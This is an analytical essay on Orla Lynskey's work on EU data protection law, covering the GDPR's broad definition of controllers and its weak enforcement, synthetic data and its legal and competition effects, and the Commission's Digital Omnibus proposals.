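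In *Complete and effective data protection*, Lynskey (2023) accepts most of this expansion. She thinks the law should protect people when someone uses weather data to judge whether they are likely to commit a crime. But she objects that the law also applies to nearly everyone as a controller. The Court of Justice has interpreted "controller" broadly to give people "effective and complete" protection, and she argues that trying to make protection complete may be making the law less effective.

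Suppose a student society runs a page on Facebook. Facebook collects data about the page's visitors, and under a 2018 ruling the society is jointly responsible for that collection because it made it possible. In a 2019 case about a fashion retailer, the Court held that a website is jointly responsible for collecting its visitors' data and sending them to Facebook merely because it includes a "like" button. The society may never see the data, so it can't give a visitor a copy or delete anything. It depends on Meta, which has agreed by contract to handle such requests. René Mahieu and Joris van Hoboken imagined an honest privacy notice for a website with a "like" button: "We do not know what Facebook does with the data."

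Lynskey acknowledges that the broad definition has some advantages. It allowed the campaign group NOYB to file 101 complaints against websites that sent data to the United States through Google's and Facebook's tools, which put indirect pressure on the two companies. She prefers the Court's approach in a case about Jehovah's Witnesses, where it held the religious community responsible for notes its members took while preaching because the community had organised and encouraged the preaching. That approach directs regulators towards whoever coordinates the processing. The Belgian authority used similar reasoning to examine most of the online advertising industry through a single trade body.

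The number and variety of controllers also strain the regulators, who deal with charities, political parties, global companies and neighbours arguing over doorbell cameras. No single piece of guidance suits them all. In 2019 the Irish regulator had to reassure the General Post Office that public bins outside its building would not break the GDPR. In one survey, 82% of data protection authorities said they lacked the resources to do their work.

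A year earlier, Lynskey and Giulia Gentile, then a fellow at the LSE, had argued that weak enforcement was also partly the fault of the GDPR's system for cross-border cases. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main EU base leads the investigation. Critics often blamed the Irish authority for slow progress against technology companies. *Deficient by Design?* (Gentile and Lynskey, 2022) argues that the system gives the lead authority too much weight, leaves national procedures to diverge and gives complainants too little say, so the law does not apply equally across the EU.

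They would start with the existing rules, for instance by having the European Commission take legal action against countries whose authorities don't cooperate. They are wary of handing cross-border complaints to one central EU body, because companies might capture it more easily and individuals would lose their local point of contact. They treat new procedural legislation as a last resort. The Commission proposed such legislation in July 2023, and the EU adopted it in 2025.

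These findings make the argument of the 2023 article harder to prove. The law's application to student societies doesn't explain why an investigation of Meta takes years in Dublin. Lynskey cites a review of 26 studies that found widespread non-compliance, including evidence that 85% of Europe's most visited websites kept tracking people who had opted out. This shows that the law isn't working well, but not that its breadth is the cause. She concedes that nobody can yet draw that conclusion with authority, and calls for more research. Her case is strongest where compliance is impossible, because more money or better cooperation between regulators would not let the student society delete data it has never held.

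### Patching the cracks

Courts and regulators have coped by applying the law flexibly. Lynskey's main example is *GC and Others* (2019), a case about Google's search engine. The GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or religion, unless an exception applies, and none readily fits a search engine, which links to pages of every kind. Read literally, the rule would have made Google's search business illegal. The Court held that the prohibition applied to Google only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google therefore has to act only when somebody asks it to remove a link, which turns the prohibition into a right that people have to exercise for themselves.

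Lynskey argues that the Court's reasoning rewards companies for designing products that can't comply, although few people would have wanted the Court to shut down search engines. She asks whether the makers of a tool like ChatGPT could use the same reasoning to avoid duties that don't suit their technology. The reasoning also makes the law less predictable, since the GDPR contains no test of a controller's capabilities.

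Regulators can be flexible too, by trying persuasion first and punishing only those who don't cooperate. The GDPR leaves limited room for this because authorities must handle every complaint, though only "to the extent appropriate". In Britain, the regulator handled 40,000 complaints in 2021–2022 and issued four fines under the GDPR. It did not fine two police forces that had secretly recorded more than 200,000 phone calls, some with victims and witnesses, because it had decided to be more lenient with public bodies. Elsewhere, authorities have fined individuals over the position of their security cameras. Lynskey doesn't rule out flexible enforcement, but she wants regulators to publish clear criteria for it. She also suggests that legislators may have to reconsider who must comply with the law, and with which parts.

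### Gentile's reply

In *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection*, Gentile (2025) responds to critics of data protection law, including her former co-author. She argues that their complaints resemble a wider attack on human rights, which critics also call too broad, too costly and too hard to enforce. She accepts that many complaints have merit, but warns against treating particular failures, such as *GC*, as proof that the whole approach has failed. In her view, the law's breadth lets people and regulators scrutinise powerful companies, and even imperfect procedures force those companies to explain themselves. She therefore considers it short-sighted to reduce the law's reach as AI develops.

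Gentile's warning about how politicians might use the criticism is reasonable. She points to a British bill, since abandoned, that treated data protection as a set of procedures and barely mentioned fundamental rights. More recently, the Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus, the package of changes to EU digital laws that CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) examines. But Lynskey defends the broad definition and wants to make the right to data protection work better. Gentile also doesn't say what a controller should do when it cannot comply. A law can allow the scrutiny of Meta that she values without imposing the same duties on a student society.

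### Are the two articles consistent?

In 2019 Lynskey worried that data protection law might not cover a harmful system such as PredPol, because its data might not count as personal. In 2023 she objected that too many people count as controllers for the law to work. These positions are largely compatible, since she can want the law to cover a map of crime hotspots and still think that a student society should have fewer duties than Durham Constabulary.

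Her view of the definition changed somewhat. In 2019 she thought that Purtova was right to ask whether the law was becoming an attempt to regulate everything, and that *YS* might still be good law. By 2023 she considered the broad definition desirable and *YS* an anomaly.

A broader definition of personal data has the drawback of also creating more controllers. If a police force's hotspot map is personal data, a map of local burglaries on a residents' group's website presumably is too. Lynskey could reply that the residents should have lighter duties than the police, but she has not yet specified those duties or the legal test for who qualifies for them.

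## Synthetic data and her later public work on AI

It is harder to say whether data are personal when the people they describe do not exist. Lynskey examined this problem with Michal Gal, a law professor at the University of Haifa, in *Synthetic Data*, an article they circulated in April 2023 and published in the *Iowa Law Review* in 2024. Legislators had mostly assumed that anyone who wanted data about people would have to collect them from people. Gal and Lynskey (2023) argue that existing laws balance values such as privacy, security and the usefulness of data, and that synthetic data, which are artificially generated, upset that balance.

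### How developers make synthetic data

A company training a warehouse robot to recognise boxes needs thousands of pictures with labels showing where the boxes are, and it usually pays people to add the labels. A computer program that generates the pictures places each box itself, so nobody has to label them by hand. It can also generate odd shapes and bad lighting that a camera would seldom capture. Gal and Lynskey quote an entrepreneur's estimate that a picture costing $6 from a labelling service could be generated for six cents, according to *Synthetic data real world legal issues*, a summary of their article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

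Gal and Lynskey classify methods of generating synthetic data by how much collected data they need. Some transform a collected dataset, for instance by slightly shifting each patient's age at random or by building a new dataset with the same averages and correlations.

Other methods get more use out of a small dataset. A common one uses two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. One network generates fake pictures of stop signs, and the other, trained on real pictures, classifies pictures as real or fake. The first keeps adjusting its output until the second can no longer distinguish the fakes from real pictures.

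Simulation needs little or no collected data. DeepMind's program for the board game Go started from the rules and learned from games it played against itself. A simulation can still depend indirectly on the world, such as when a programmer limits how fast people in a synthetic video can run based on how he has seen people run.

Gal and Lynskey repeated a prediction that 60% of the data used to train AI worldwide would be synthetic by 2024. It is hard to tell whether that happened, because AI developers rarely disclose the make-up of their training data. The legal argument depends on synthetic data being common, but not on its exact share.

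### A hospital's synthetic patients

A hospital might want to let an insurer study its records of 10,000 patients without revealing who they are. It could train a model on the real records and use it to generate 10,000 fictional patients with similar patterns of age, diet and illness. Data protection law covers the training because the real records are personal data. It is less clear whether the law also covers the fictional records.

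A fictional record might still point to a real person. If only one man in the area has a certain rare disease, and the model reproduces his combination of age, postcode and diagnosis, a neighbour could recognise him. The hospital can reduce this risk by adding random noise, but that tends to make the data least accurate for small groups, whose members are often the easiest to identify. Releasing the model instead of the records might not help. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, warn that either can pose privacy risks, while researchers and regulators still largely assess anonymity one dataset at a time.

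Regulators and legal commentators presume that data generated from real patients' records are personal unless someone shows that the risk of identification is remote, according to *Are synthetic health data personal data*, from DARE UK, a British programme on research using sensitive data. CPRD (2023), the UK medicines regulator's research data service, says that there is no single answer and that each controller must assess its own datasets in context. The hospital would therefore have to look for records like that of the man with the rare disease before treating the set as anonymous.

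Lynskey put the point more strongly in a seminar on the paper, which she gave at CIPIL, Cambridge's centre for intellectual property and information law, while she was at the LSE. In her abstract, she said she would "refute" the claim that synthetic data are not personal data and so fall outside the GDPR. That claim is general, so a single synthetic dataset with a recognisable patient is enough to disprove it. She can't mean that all synthetic data are personal, since a simulated game of Go, for example, contains no information about a person.

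Suppose nobody can identify a patient from the hospital's fictional records, but the insurer still finds that people who eat a high-fat diet get more heart disease. In Gal and Lynskey's illustration, Ann belongs to a community that eats such a diet, so the insurer may infer that she is at higher risk and could charge her more, even if she has never been to the hospital. If a convincing replica of real data can affect people in this way, Gal and Lynskey write, "the threat to individuals' fundamental rights will be the same".

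The GDPR does give Ann some protection, because the insurer uses her own details when it applies its findings to her. She can ask what data it holds about her and correct its record of her address or diet. But she has no such rights over the synthetic records, which contain nothing about her, so she would find it hard to challenge the pattern the insurer found in them.

She has even less protection if the insurer raises prices for her whole district without looking at anyone individually. Gal and Lynskey discuss a similar risk in the United States, where the law bars health insurers from discriminating against people with existing medical conditions. An insurer could use synthetic data to find the areas where those conditions are common and set its prices by area. They saw this as a possible danger of the merger between UnitedHealth, a large insurer, and Change Healthcare, a company that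 processes medical claims.

Gal and Lynskey conclude that lawmakers and courts must either extend privacy law to more of these inferences or let synthetic data undercut some of the values the law protects. Extending the law could restrict a great many harmless uses of data, and they leave open where to draw the line. This is a serious gap, given that Lynskey argued in 2023 that data protection law already applied to too many controllers.

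### Market power and excessive accuracy

In 2019 Lynskey treated control over data as a source of power that market analysis tends to miss. With Gal, she argues that synthetic data could weaken that power in some markets, because a start-up with a small dataset could expand it enough to compete. Fewer mergers would then be harmful, and there would be less reason to make large companies share their data, as the EU's Digital Markets Act requires the biggest search engines to do. Gal and Lynskey expect this to justify a more "hands-off" approach in some markets.

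They don't expect competition authorities to have less work in every area. Cartel law depends on proof of an agreement between companies. If companies train pricing algorithms on synthetic data about their rivals' behaviour, the algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any such agreement. Legislators would then have to rewrite the prohibition to cover this conduct.

The article is more permissive about mergers than Lynskey's earlier work, which proposed a separate test for mergers involving data. The two positions are compatible, because that test concerned fundamental rights, and a merger can harm people's privacy even if rivals have all the data they need. But if start-ups can generate the data they lack, the case for placing a "special responsibility" on the largest data holders is weaker.

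Gal and Lynskey also consider data quality, meaning that a dataset neither omits nor misrepresents relevant features. Their example is a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past applicants' CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities, such as captaining a women's football team. A developer could add CVs from fictional women to correct the imbalance. Gal and Lynskey think courts should take synthetic data into account where a company could use them cheaply and easily to reduce illegal harm, though they don't regard such data as a cure for discrimination.

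Better data can also do harm. A shop that knows the most a customer will pay can charge her that much, and a political campaign that knows her opinions can tailor its messages to manipulate her. Gal and Lynskey add that accurate profiles make people "more readable" and may leave them less room to change. Lynskey had written about this in a 2018 chapter on how platforms use the "legibility" of their users to accentuate inequality.

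Gal and Lynskey propose that the law should regulate the collection of data less and its uses and effects more. It should rely less on consent and individual control and more on people's welfare, and it should cover inferences and harms to groups as well as private data about individuals. Laws against deception and discrimination can stay as they are, because they already apply to outcomes whatever the source of the data. Where accuracy itself does harm, they discuss proposals by Paul Ohm and Aileen Nielsen to build friction into algorithms or cap their accuracy. Where people need an explanation of a decision, Gal and Lynskey suggest that developers might use synthetic data to train a system but not to test it.

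Gilbert + Tobin object that this would replace fairly tangible legal concepts with a much more qualitative judgement about social benefit and harm. The objection has force because the hospital can test whether its fictional records reveal a patient, but an official deciding whether the insurer's use of them reduced welfare would need to say whose welfare counts, since charging Ann more might let healthy customers pay less.

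### The assumptions behind the data

Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2025), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, accept much of the article but say that its classification leaves out the assumptions that anyone generating data relies on about the "ground truth", meaning how the world actually works. They consider these assumptions at least as important as the link to collected data. Given three data points, for instance, a developer could assume that they lie on a straight line, a parabola or a triangle, and would generate quite different data in each case.

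Synthetic data with no link to collected data can therefore be very reliable, while synthetic data with a close link can be misleading. A simulated game of Go is accurate because the rules are known. Synthetic CVs are riskier, even if a developer starts from real ones, because Amazon's past hiring may have been biased in which women it hired as well as how many. The developer has to guess what the CVs of the women Amazon should have hired would look like. Once the synthetic CVs are added, the dataset looks complete and the guess is hard to see.

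Cofone and his co-authors keep three categories but define them by these assumptions. Transformed data preserve chosen features of a collected dataset, usually with some loss of accuracy. Augmented data add to a collected dataset to bring it closer to the truth, and simulated data are based almost entirely on background knowledge.

This weakens the argument about competition most. A start-up can augment its data, but so can the dominant company, which has more to work from. The dominant company is also likely to have more unusual cases, which matter because AI models trained on too much synthetic data can lose rare cases altogether, a failure researchers call model collapse. Companies also often merge to get a different kind of data, as when Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick, and they could not get that by generating more of the data they already have. Cofone and colleagues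 therefore expect that start-ups will rarely catch up. They offer no measurements, and acknowledge that this will vary between markets.

Their best example of a field where newcomers could compete is protein folding, in which DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. The example doesn't fit their theory perfectly, because AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades and made public. Free access to collected data seems to have mattered as well as a good understanding of chemistry.

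They also doubt that synthetic data will often make profiles too accurate. Fictional customers normally have the same features as the real ones in the dataset, so adding them won't reveal that a customer is pregnant if nothing in the data pointed to it before, though it might make a shop more confident in a guess it could already make. Cofone and his co-authors suggest that legislators might do better to ban or regulate the harmful use directly.

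Gal and Lynskey had said that synthetic data strengthen the case for regulating how people use data rather than where the data come from. The response calls for attention to both, including disclosure of the assumptions that went into the data. This improves on the original proposal, because a regulator who finds that a hiring tool rejects women would need those assumptions to work out why. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026), a more recent technical paper, supports this view. It warns that using synthetic data for unsuitable problems can produce biased models or misleading conclusions, which could cause harm in clinical trials, diagnosis, welfare and finance.

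Lynskey might agree. In her Cambridge abstract, she also said she would refute the claim that synthetic data can make decisions more accurate and fair, which is more sceptical than much of the article.

### The Digital Omnibus

Gal and Lynskey had considered extending the law, but in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it to reduce compliance costs. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029.

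One change concerned the definition of personal data. Suppose the hospital pseudonymises its records by replacing patients' names with code numbers, keeps the list that links the two, and sends the coded records to a software company. Under the Commission's proposal, the hospital's ability to identify the patients would not by itself make the records personal data for the company. If the company had no realistic way of identifying the patients itself, it would not have to comply with the GDPR when using the records. The change would probably also make it easier for a company that received synthetic records to argue that the GDPR did not apply to its use of them.

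The EU's data protection authorities objected to the change. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). National governments had opposed it since February 2026, and on 21 October they agreed on a common position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the present definition and add wording to clarify pseudonymisation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

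Governments were more receptive to the proposals on AI training. The Commission wanted to confirm that developers could rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data. This legal ground doesn't require consent, but the developer must weigh its interests against people's rights. The governments' version clarifies the legal ground and allows some use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes this version as opening up personal data for AI training. Campaigners call it a blanket permission, according to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The title of noyb's *AI* (2026) refers to "digital expropriation". Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, had criticised the Commission's original version for creating more problems than it solved.

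Easier access to real data would also give developers less reason to use synthetic data, since one of its main attractions is avoiding the restrictions on personal data. A developer who can lawfully train on real patients' records may not generate synthetic ones.

The GDPR changes were still under negotiation in late 2026. The governments and the European Parliament must agree on a text, and they can't begin their talks with the Commission until the Parliament has a position. Its members tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Stroebele Romero found the opposing camps still far apart in early October. On 19 November a coalition urged legislators not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification, in an appeal published by the French human rights league, LDH (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*,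 2026). The Parliament has moved faster on the AI Act, approving changes to simplify it in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), but those are separate from the GDPR changes.

Gal and Lynskey's article came out before the Omnibus, so it is not evidence of Lynskey's view of the package.

### Other public statements

Lynskey has said little publicly about AI outside her academic articles. On 27 July 2023 she published a post about educational technology, "Automation in education – is EdTech a threat to public values?", on the LSE's European politics blog. In 2025 she took part in a panel at UCL on AI and the employed Bar, the barristers who work for companies, government departments and other organisations instead of practising independently.
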